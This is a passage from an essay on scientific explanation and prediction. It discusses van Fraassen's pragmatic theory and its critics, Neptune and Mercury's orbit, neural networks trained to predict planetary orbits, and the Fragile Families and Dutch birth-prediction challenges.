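Mueller and colleagues thus cite him in support of something close to the view he rejected. They cite the 1977 article, not the 1980 book, and Salmon says only that the earlier articles anticipated the book "to some extent". But the article and the book's chapter share a title that refers to pragmatics, the study of how language depends on the people who use it. In the book, van Fraassen says that talk of a theory explaining a fact is shorthand. It means that the theory provides a telling answer to a question about the fact, given certain alternatives and a certain kind of reason. He would fit better under the review's "relativist/pragmatist"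 view.

### Can any truth explain any other?

Van Fraassen's theory depends heavily on the relevance relation, but his definitions put no limits on it. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that without such limits almost anything can explain almost anything. Their proof, which Cani quotes in a later version by Kitcher, works for any two truths. Let A be "Anders Ångström was Swedish" and let B be "the copper and the water reached 22.5° C". Let the contrast class X contain only B and its denial. In logic, one can define a relation by listing the things it relates, so let R be the relation that holds only between A and the pair of B and X.

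All three presuppositions are now true. B is true, its denial is false, and A is a true proposition that bears R to B and X. The question arises as long as K includes B and does not rule out A. Its only direct answer is that the copper and the water reached 22.5° C because Ångström was Swedish.

Some people do ask about the influence of the stars. Kitcher and Salmon imagined someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date, and whose relevance relation is astral influence. On van Fraassen's theory, a true description of the stars and planets could then be an answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought that we should reject the question, because according to present-day science the stars have no such influence, but that van Fraassen had no way to reject it. If he added a rule against such relations, they argued, he would have to accept that theories have an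 objective virtue besides agreeing with the observable facts.

Alan Richardson replied that van Fraassen already had a rule: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Lloyd and Anderson (1993) took up his reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. On their reading, accepted science first limits the possible reasons, and the context then selects from those that remain. No accepted theory includes astral influence, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy too.

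The sentence they quote does state such a rule, but a later passage in the same chapter conflicts with it. Van Fraassen discusses an electrical conductor that warped during a short circuit at a power station. He says that if someone asks what events led up to the warping, the relevant answers include human error, moisture in the switches and "even spells cast by witches", because the evaluation of answers comes later. Spells are not scientifically relevant, so in this passage, at least, he seems to have relied on the three tests to reject bad answers.

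The tests can rule out answers that appeal to witchcraft, and probably those that appeal to astrology. If K implies that nobody cast an effective spell, the witchcraft answer fails the first test. The planets were where the astrologer says they were, but on accepted theories their positions did not make one date more likely than another, so the astrological answer fails the second.

The answer about Ångström is harder to rule out. K(Q) may include known facts that don't imply the fact to be explained, such as the fact that either Ångström was not Swedish or the copper and the water reached 22.5° C. This statement is true because its second half is true, but it doesn't imply its second half. Combined with the answer that Ångström was Swedish, however, it does imply that they reached 22.5° C, so the answer would get the highest marks. Any sensible person would leave such a statement out of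 K(Q), but van Fraassen's theory doesn't explain why they should.

Lloyd and Anderson have a better argument about what limits on relevance could achieve. Salmon had hoped to get these limits from Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, a complete account of everything objectively relevant to an event, about which actual explanations give partial information. Lloyd and Anderson replied that nobody can consult this text, so we have to find out what is relevant from current science. In their example, Bill asks why one person in a study developed lung cancer, and he wants an answer in terms of smoking. To reject the question, Dick would need a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, and can't just rely on a tarot reader who told him so. Lloyd and Anderson concluded that believers in objective relevance and followers of van Fraassen would accept and reject the same questions,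 and would disagree only about what objectivity is.

This may be right about astrology and smoking, but it doesn't help with the flagpole. The height of the pole and the length of the shadow are both scientifically relevant, because the same equation connects them, but the equation doesn't make either one the reason for the other. If context alone determines which explains which, then the shadow explains the pole's height whenever someone asks for any fact from which optics lets us calculate that height. Van Fraassen could accept this and say that people rarely ask such questions. His critics would say that someone who asks this is asking how to work out the height, not why the pole is that high.

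Woodward's test separates the pole from the shadow, but it depends on claims about what would happen if something were different. Van Fraassen thought that the truth of such claims depends on context, so science does not contain them. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, and I say that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. You know that Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse first, so you say there would be no explosion. Van Fraassen held that we need not be contradicting each other, because we are keeping different things fixed. Woodward's later definition of an intervention removes much of this dependence on context. An intervention that lights the fuse affects other things only through the burning fuse, so the fuse stays connected and the barrel explodes.

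### Explanation as communication

Peter Achinstein, who had a pragmatic theory of his own, objected that van Fraassen's theory was not really pragmatic. There is something to this, because although people's interests help determine which question they are asking, what counts as a direct answer doesn't depend on who is asking or what they already know once the topic, contrast class and relevance relation are fixed. Context still affects how good the answer is, through K and K(Q). Achinstein used the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1911 explained how atoms scatter alpha particles by proposing that each atom has a nucleus. According to Cani, Achinstein thought this explanation succeeded partly because physicists already looked for explanations of such things in the microscopic structure of matter. Cani adds that we can still believe Rutherford was describing something real, so a realist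 can accept van Fraassen's theory of why-questions without accepting constructive empiricism.

Salmon doubted that every explanation answers a why-question. When an airliner crashed on take-off during a snowstorm in Denver, he wondered how it could have flipped onto its back. News reports mentioned two possibilities, turbulence from another plane and ice on only one wing. Salmon thought both were satisfactory answers to his question, although he did not yet know which was true. Neither is a direct answer in van Fraassen's sense unless the turbulence or ice it cites was actually there.

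Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, try to include the listener in a mathematical theory. In their example, Alice comes back from a work trip, and her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" she says. Bob can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he already knew she had been in Rome, or that it had rained there all week, her answer would be much less helpful.

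They represent this with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how they depend on each other. Let A be 1 if Alice was in Rome, B be 1 if it was sunny there, and C be 1 if she went to a tanning salon. Each is 0 otherwise. Then E, which is 1 if she has a tan, is

E = max(C, min(A, B))

In other words, Alice has a tan if she went to the salon, or if she was in Rome and it was sunny. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value. Suppose Alice was in Rome, it was sunny, and she didn't go to a salon. If we set A to 0, then E becomes 0, so being in Rome was a cause of her tan. Setting B to 0 has the same effect, so the sunshine was also a cause. Which cause Alice should mention depends on what Bob already knows. If he knew about her trip but not about the weather, "It was sunny" would be the better answer.

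Harding and colleagues agree with Kitcher and Salmon that van Fraassen left relevance unanalysed, though it is what a theory of explanation ought to analyse. They assume that "why" and "because" are about dependence, usually causal dependence, and try to derive other features of good explanations from the way people communicate. The example of Jones, a man who takes birth-control pills, shows why they need this assumption. Peter Gärdenfors had earlier proposed that an explanation is information that would have made a fact less surprising to the listener. Hearing about the pills might well make someone who doesn't realise that Jones is a man less surprised that Jones isn't pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he isn't. Harding and colleagues also disagree with van Fraassen's view that explaining is no different in kind from describing. Suppose Alice was in Rome, but it rained there all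 week and she got her tan at a salon. Bob may still be glad to hear that she was in Rome, but that doesn't explain her tan.

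## Planetary orbits: Newton's theory and a neural network

By the middle of the first millennium BC, Babylonian astronomers could forecast eclipses of the moon. From records kept over generations, they had noticed that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, so they predicted possible eclipses by looking up those from 223 months earlier. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin used the Babylonians as an example of people who could forecast very well without understanding what they forecast. Knowing that the moon also went dark 223 months ago would not do much to explain why it went dark last night.

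Astronomers can now explain why the cycle works. A lunar eclipse needs a full moon, and the moon must also be close to the plane in which the earth orbits the sun. Full moons come every 29.53 days, and the moon crosses that plane in the same direction every 27.21 days. The two conditions coincide again after about 6,585 days, because that is the length of both 223 of the first period and 242 of the second. The two totals differ by about 50 minutes, so each sequence of eclipses 18 years apart ends after twelve centuries or more. Anyone who knows why the cycle works can calculate when a sequence will end, but the rule alone gives no reason to expect an end.

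### One planet found and another not

Newton's theory both explains and predicts the motions of the planets, and its failures have also been informative. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers calculated its path from Newton's laws, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. By the early 1840s the planet had strayed from this path by more than a minute of arc, about a thirtieth of the apparent width of the moon. Douglas points out that when a deduction like this fails, either one of the particular conditions it assumed is wrong or the law is.

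Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept Newton's law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated. Until that night the hypothesis of an unknown planet was a self-evidencing explanation in Hempel's sense, because the only evidence for it was the deviation in Uranus's orbit that it explained.

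Le Verrier and Adams also had some luck. They took their starting distance for Neptune from Bode's law, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives roughly the distances of the then-known planets from the sun, in units of the earth's distance, except for a gap between Mars and Jupiter. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts that Uranus was then discovered near the distance the pattern gave for the next planet (the pattern gives 19.6, and the true distance is 19.2). In 1801 astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres in the gap. But for Neptune the pattern gives 38.8, and the true distance is 30.1. Le Verrier's orbit was therefore badly wrong, although it gave nearly the right direction for the planet in 1846.

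Mercury's orbit was harder to explain. The point at which the planet comes closest to the sun moves slowly forward, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 Le Verrier found that their pull did not account for all of this movement. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. He proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, later known as Vulcan, using the same form of argument he had used for Neptune. Observers looked for Vulcan for decades, and several reported seeing it, but it does not exist.

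In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance. Hall proposed replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016. If the exponent is 2 + d, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πd radians each time round, and Mercury goes round 415 times a century:

π × 0.00000016 × 415 ≈ 0.00021 radians ≈ 43 arcseconds

Albert Einstein obtained the same figure in November 1915 from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. According to this theory, the extra advance in each orbit is

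6πGM ÷ c²a(1 − e²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a Mercury's average distance from the sun and e a measure of how elongated its orbit is. Putting in the values gives 0.0000005 radians per orbit, and again 43 arcseconds a century.

### Why a prediction might count for more

Einstein and Hall both knew about the 43 arcseconds before they started, so they accommodated it rather than predicting it in Douglas's sense. But Hall chose his exponent to give the right answer, whereas Einstein could not adjust anything in his formula, because astronomers had already measured every quantity in it for other purposes.

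Douglas thinks that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Her reason, which she takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is that a scientist who already knows a result may "fudge" the theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing. Hall's exponent is a clear example of a fudge, and it failed when applied to the moon. It implies that the moon's orbit should turn by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and within about ten years Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion had ruled that out.

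By this standard, the bending of starlight should have counted for more than Mercury's orbit. Einstein predicted that light grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and British astronomers reported roughly this amount after the solar eclipse of 1919. Yet the historian Stephen Brush found that physicists of the time gave the result little extra credit for having been predicted in advance. Some philosophers think the physicists were right. On their view, which Douglas attributes to Robin Collins, what matters is how the evidence bears on the theory, regardless of which came first.

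The case of Mercury partly supports Collins. Once we see that the formula has nothing to adjust, it hardly matters when Einstein learned the figure. But one can also fudge by choosing between theories. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's advance from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds, which Einstein later gave as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So a prediction helps guard against this, and it is most useful where we can't check the theory itself for fudging, as in the extreme case of a learned model with a hundred million adjustable numbers.

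### Explanations as a source of new predictions

Salmon asked why Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of everything and can calculate the whole future, would also want explanations. Douglas builds her account of explanation on this puzzle. She answers that the demon might not want them, but that people have limited minds and face a complicated world, and explanations help them work out what else to expect.

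Douglas thinks the symmetry thesis was too strict because it required that an explanation could have predicted the very event it explains. In her view, an explanation "need only enable us to make further predictions", which then test it. The hypothesis that led to Neptune fits this well, since it explained the past wandering of Uranus and also predicted a point of light in a certain part of the sky. Her account also covers paresis, because the explanation gave doctors a reason to look for the bacterium in patients' brains. By contrast, we can't make any predictions, or at least any true ones, from Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. Douglas concludes that such a story is not a scientific explanation, even if it describes causes.

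One objection is that people also want explanations for reasons other than prediction. In *Machine Learning*, the introduction to a journal issue on prediction without explanation, Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022) summarise such an argument by Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović. These three hold that explanations also satisfy curiosity and give understanding, and that machine learning breaks the link between explanation and prediction by supplying predictions without explanations. AlphaFold 2, a learned model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but does not explain how they fold. If explanations mattered only for making predictions, biologists should now care less about folding.

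This objection is weaker than it looks. Boge and colleagues quote Greg Bowman, who directs a project that simulates protein folding, on what AlphaFold 2 leaves out. Among other things, he wants to know how to design drugs that switch proteins off. He is asking for more predictions, about what would happen if somebody intervened, and Douglas could say that biologists still want the explanation because they want these predictions.

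I find it harder to see how Douglas's account could define what an explanation is. Le Verrier's explanation was correct before Galle looked for Neptune, because Neptune was already pulling on Uranus. The Vulcan hypothesis produced many testable predictions but explained nothing, because Vulcan didn't exist. Bode's law, which is only a pattern in a list of numbers, produced two successful predictions. New predictions give scientists a reason to trust one explanation over another, and Douglas may be right that a scientific explanation has to offer them, but they can't be what distinguishes Le Verrier's explanation from a pattern like Bode's law.

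### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could not say why planets follow ellipses, and Newton could. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a learned model that predicts orbits had made the same step. (A foundation model is one that people train on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks.)

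They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. The network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. A transformer of this kind works with a fixed set of symbols, so they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained the network to predict the next position from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

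On solar systems that were not in its training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A planet doesn't move far in one step, so a fairer comparison is with the guess that it will stay where it is. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

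A network contains no equations to compare with Newton's, so Vafa and colleagues tested how it handled a new task given only a few examples. A physicist who knows Newton's theory and sees a few of the forces on a planet can work out the rest. If the network had something like Newton's theory inside it, a little further training (fine-tuning) should have let it do the same.

In one test they used orbits from our solar system, gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The predicted forces had the wrong sizes and directions. As a check, they gave the same task to a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based its answers on the two most similar examples. This method did well, so the examples contained enough information for the task.

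In another test they fine-tuned the network to predict only the strength of the force, using about 10,000 solar systems. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, a technique called symbolic regression. The right answer is that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions, which they called galaxies, and got five different laws:

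| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these laws do not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to the simple method's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which overstates the result a little. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which gives the same output for the same input whichever sample the input comes from. The five formulas are more likely five poor fits to something that no short formula describes. This is still evidence against the idea that the network had found Newton's law.

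### What the orbits could have taught it

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other because it is small compared with the star's. Every simulated planet therefore moves in a perfect ellipse, without deviations like those of Uranus, and Kepler's laws are enough to predict its motion. Newton's theory predicts real planets better than Kepler's laws do largely because real planets disturb each other's orbits, so this network could gain very little from Newton's theory during training.

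A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path, so a network given only positions can't work out the mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in both tests. In the first they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was always 1, and in the second they supplied two true forces from every test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. That network did no better, and the search gave a force proportional to m₁ divided by e^r.

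The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks seemed to have learned only as much about the board as they needed for the next move, and the network trained on orbits may likewise have learned only what it needed for the next position.

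### Would different training recover the law?

Earlier work had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from a learned model. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. One part of the network calculated an influence between each pair of bodies. The researchers built in Newton's third law by making the influences within a pair equal and opposite. They built in his second law by making each body's acceleration the total influence on it divided by a number for that body, its mass. Symbolic regression on the trained part gave Newton's formula for gravity, which predicted the orbits better than the network did. The design included much of Newton's mechanics, but not the law of gravity or the masses.

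Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the smallest change that would help an ordinary transformer. They thought the 7,000 bins were part of the problem, since the network starts training with no information about which bins are next to each other. They found that the published network had only roughly recovered the order of the bins. They therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up.

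The most important change was to how much of the past a network could see. Over a short interval, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × interval²

so a network that sees only two positions has to supply the acceleration itself. Liu and colleagues tried to read the force off the internal activity of such a network as a simple weighted sum, and could do so almost perfectly. From a network that saw 100 positions they could read the force less well, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian one made better predictions, because a curve fitted through many points suffers less from noise.

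Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. With stars of different masses, as in the original experiment, a network would need at least a third position to compute how strongly the star pulls. Restricting the network to two positions also builds in a fact about Newtonian mechanics, though a much weaker one than Lemos and colleagues built in. And being able to read the force off a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The same problem comes up again with a small network trained to add.

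Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes the network and so may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that, during fine-tuning, the deeper parts of the network stopped representing things that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas fairly well, since three of the five contain only a mass. When they left the network unchanged and read the force off with a weighted sum, the result followed the inverse-square law closely, with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

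Vafa and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. They argued that researchers can often read several different things off the same network, and that this does not show which of them the network relies on. Both sides may be right, because the network may contain information about the force and fine-tuning may fail to use it. In that case, the network would still lack what made Newton's theory so useful to physicists, who can retain the theory when they apply it to a new problem.

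Two later papers report partial successes. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities, without labels for any physical quantity. The model's internal frequencies scaled as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. The match is impressive, but it is to a regularity that Newton's theory explains, not to the force behind that regularity.

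Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the method of predicting the next symbol and added various kinds of help. They measured how closely the predicted forces matched the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle away. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the plain network scored 0.337. The best of their nine versions scored 0.544, roughly equivalent to always being 57 degrees off. That version measured positions from the star and was also trained to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved. A different version, which compared the positions and motions of pairs of bodies, made the best forecasts of ordinary orbits, with less than half the error. But the version that was better at forces forecast more accurately on very elongated orbits and over longer periods.

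This fits Liu and colleagues' speculation that knowing about forces helps with unfamiliar cases, but the evidence is thin because the scores for force come from a single training run of each version.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the original experiment the starkest example of a gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that one can't simply extract an explanation from a finished network, and that training must encourage the network to form one. The work of Lemos and colleagues supports the claim about training, but the claim about extraction is less secure because it is still unclear how much of the failure was due to fine-tuning.

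Some commentary went much further, such as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, whose full title says that AI models are not ready to make scientific discoveries. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it concerns one kind of network, trained only to predict the next position in a world where ellipses were enough. In the same paper, networks trained on a much simpler problem, moving along a line with a handful of positions, did fairly well on the corresponding test. Vafa was more careful, saying in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that there seemed to be "a long way to go" even for basic mechanics.

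Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. But in the instructions they called the force values "outcomes" and didn't identify them as forces, so applying Newton's law first required guessing that it was relevant. Much stronger models have come out since.

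## Forecasting children's lives: when a truer model predicts worse

The network trained on orbits made very good forecasts, though it may have learned nothing that explains them. Social scientists who study children's lives have nearly the opposite problem. The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, and by 2020 researchers had published more than 750 articles using its data. If those articles explain how circumstances shape children's lives, one might expect researchers to be able to use the same data to predict how a particular child will turn out.

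In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition they held to measure how well life outcomes can be predicted. The data came from a study whose staff had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children in five rounds between birth and age nine, tested the children and visited their homes. The organisers could therefore give the competing teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families.

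A sixth round, at age fifteen, was complete, but outside researchers had not yet seen the results. The organisers chose six outcomes from it: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They released these outcomes for half the families and asked teams to predict them for the rest. During the competition, teams could check their accuracy on an eighth of the families. The final scores came from the remaining three-eighths, and 160 teams made valid entries.

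The score compares a team's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average of the released outcomes every time:

R² = 1 − (team's squared errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. For a score of 0.05, it was 2 or 3 per cent smaller.

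The organisers also fitted an ordinary regression with just four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than this regression, and many entries did worse.

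The teams used various methods but made similar mistakes. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries helped very little. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families that had experienced the event. As with paresis, a forecaster can be right about most people by predicting that an uncommon event won't happen to them.

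### Forty families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grades were so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. Each family's main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

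Charles (all the names are pseudonyms) had a predicted grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, and reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but that term he worked in the basement and often played video games. His mother then stopped him from working there, and his grades recovered. Bella had a happy childhood, but after she turned nine, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

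Other surprises came from things the study could have measured but hadn't. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Lola averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. When surveyed at nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four possible answers. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but the answer did not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. She averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

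Suppose two children have the same values on all 12,942 variables but get different grades. Any model must make the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Lundberg and colleagues call the error that comes from such differences irreducible. They call the rest learning error, because it arises when a model fails to find the true average for children who look alike in the data.

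*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a reply to this work, objects that an outcome is only ever irreducible relative to some body of information, so nobody can say that a life is unpredictable in itself. Lundberg and colleagues could largely agree, since they say that changing the variables changes the irreducible error. But the objection is a useful warning against treating these children's outcomes as inherently random, like the decay of uranium atoms. With more information, some outcomes would have been easier to predict. Halfway through the term, for example, Charles's mother could have predicted his grades quite well by going down to the basement.

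Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. In an earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and assumes that they act only individually or in pairs. The teams would still have had to estimate 500,500 numbers from the outcomes of 2,121 families.

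### Modelling to explain and modelling to predict

Leaving out a variable can therefore improve a model's predictions, even if the variable is a real cause. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) makes this a central example of the difference between explanatory and predictive modelling. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations. Predictive modelling uses a model or an algorithm to predict new observations, and it can use any variable that improves the predictions, provided that the variable's value is available when the prediction is made.

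These aims often require different variables. The barrel in which a wine aged helps explain its quality, but a forecaster can't use that information while the grapes are still on the vine. Conversely, gaps in a company's financial statements may help an investigator predict fraud, although they did not cause it.

The aims also call for different ways of dealing with error. Imagine that many researchers each draw a sample of the same size, fit the same kind of model, and predict the outcome for the same new person. Their average squared error has three parts:

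expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if we knew the true relationship exactly. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true relationship, and variance is how widely predictions scatter around that average. Noise corresponds to Lundberg and colleagues' irreducible error, while bias and variance make up the learning error. According to Shmueli, someone who wants to explain tries above all to avoid bias, because a biased model misrepresents the theory. Someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error, and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

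Suppose that the truth about some outcome y is

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. For instance, x₁ might be a child's school record at nine and x₂ the help that the child gets from neighbours. A researcher who leaves out x₂ misses 0.1x₂ in every prediction. The average square of this is 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, which is the cost in squared bias.

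A researcher who includes x₂ avoids this bias but does not know that its coefficient is 0.1, and has to estimate it. With a sample of n children the estimate has a variance of about 1/n, which adds about 1/n to the error of the predictions. The noise and the cost of estimating the other coefficient are practically the same either way, so only these two costs matter:

| Children in the sample | Cost of leaving x₂ out | Cost of estimating its coefficient |
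|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The truer model predicts worse with 50 children but better with 200. With 50, the estimate is typically off by about 0.14, which is more than the coefficient itself. In about a quarter of such samples the estimate is negative, and the researcher concludes that help from neighbours lowers a child's grades. With 200 children this happens in about 8 per cent of samples. Shmueli's general formula also gives 100 as the sample size at which the two models predict equally well. It shows that leaving a variable out is more likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, or when the variable is strongly correlated with others in the model.

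The larger model is "truer" only in its form, because it includes both causes. The true coefficient is 0.1, but fitting the model to 50 children may give an estimate of −0.05, which is further from the truth than the 0 implied by leaving the variable out. Anyone who knew the true coefficient would predict better by using it, whatever the size of the sample. The example therefore refutes the idea that the model with the better predictions must be closer to the truth about causes, but it doesn't refute Hempel, who required the premises of an explanation to be true.

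Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities and recommends that researchers report both, but many infer one from the other. She cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of those 52 had built or tested their predictions properly.

### Accuracy first

Leo Breiman, another statistician, argued in 2001 that his profession cared too little about prediction. In passages that Shmueli quotes, Breiman describes two cultures among statisticians. Those in the first assume that the data come from a particular kind of random process, such as a straight-line relationship plus noise, and estimate its coefficients. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman complained that statisticians had committed themselves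 almost exclusively to the first approach, and advised them to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

He bases his case on the risk that researchers will assume the wrong process. A researcher who fits a straight line to a curved relationship can still calculate a coefficient and test its significance, but the coefficient won't describe the actual relationship. Testing the model's predictions on cases not used to fit it can reveal the error.

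However, as Breiman knew, it can be hard to understand why a model predicts well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from thirty, and several of these sets may predict almost equally well while suggesting different causes. The Challenge was exactly the kind of test Breiman wanted, but algorithms of the kind he favoured hardly beat a regression with four variables, so even the teams that put accuracy first had little of it to explain.

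### Who will have a child?

A newer competition in the Netherlands gives some idea of how much the poor predictions were due to the small number of families or to the machine learning of 2017. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, describe how 147 researchers tried to predict, in entries submitted in 2024, which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey about health, relationships, values and plans, with known outcomes for 987 people to learn from. A smaller group of teams used government registers, with about four million people to learn from.

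The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines into one score what share of the people a model picked had a child and what share of the people who had a child were picked. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | Best F1 | Picked people who had a child | People who had a child and were picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 91% | 66% |
| Registers | 0.59 | 55% | 64% |

The two scores aren't quite comparable, because births were more common in the survey group. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still did better. Adding data on more than about 100,000 people made little difference to the register model. Newer methods didn't help much either. A large language model trained further on written-out life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the winning collection of decision trees.

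The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries did not beat it. An intention is presumably one of the causes of a birth, not just a sign of it in the way a barometer reading is a sign of a storm. But "she had a child because she meant to" doesn't explain why she wanted a child at that time, which is what theories of fertility try to explain. Sivak (2023) had already reported from a pilot that the factors these theories identify were "important but not very predictive".

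Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could have achieved. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child and luck determined who had a child. Each month, a couple who wanted a child had a certain chance of conceiving, and each pregnancy had a certain chance of ending in a birth. Some couples who didn't want a child had one because their contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception.

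The best real model, at 0.76, fell well short of this. Some of the shortfall must come from missing information and imperfect methods, but some probably comes from luck that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a partner. However, with better knowledge of biology, researchers might be able to predict some of what is modeled as luck in the simulation.

### Do poor predictions refute the explanations?

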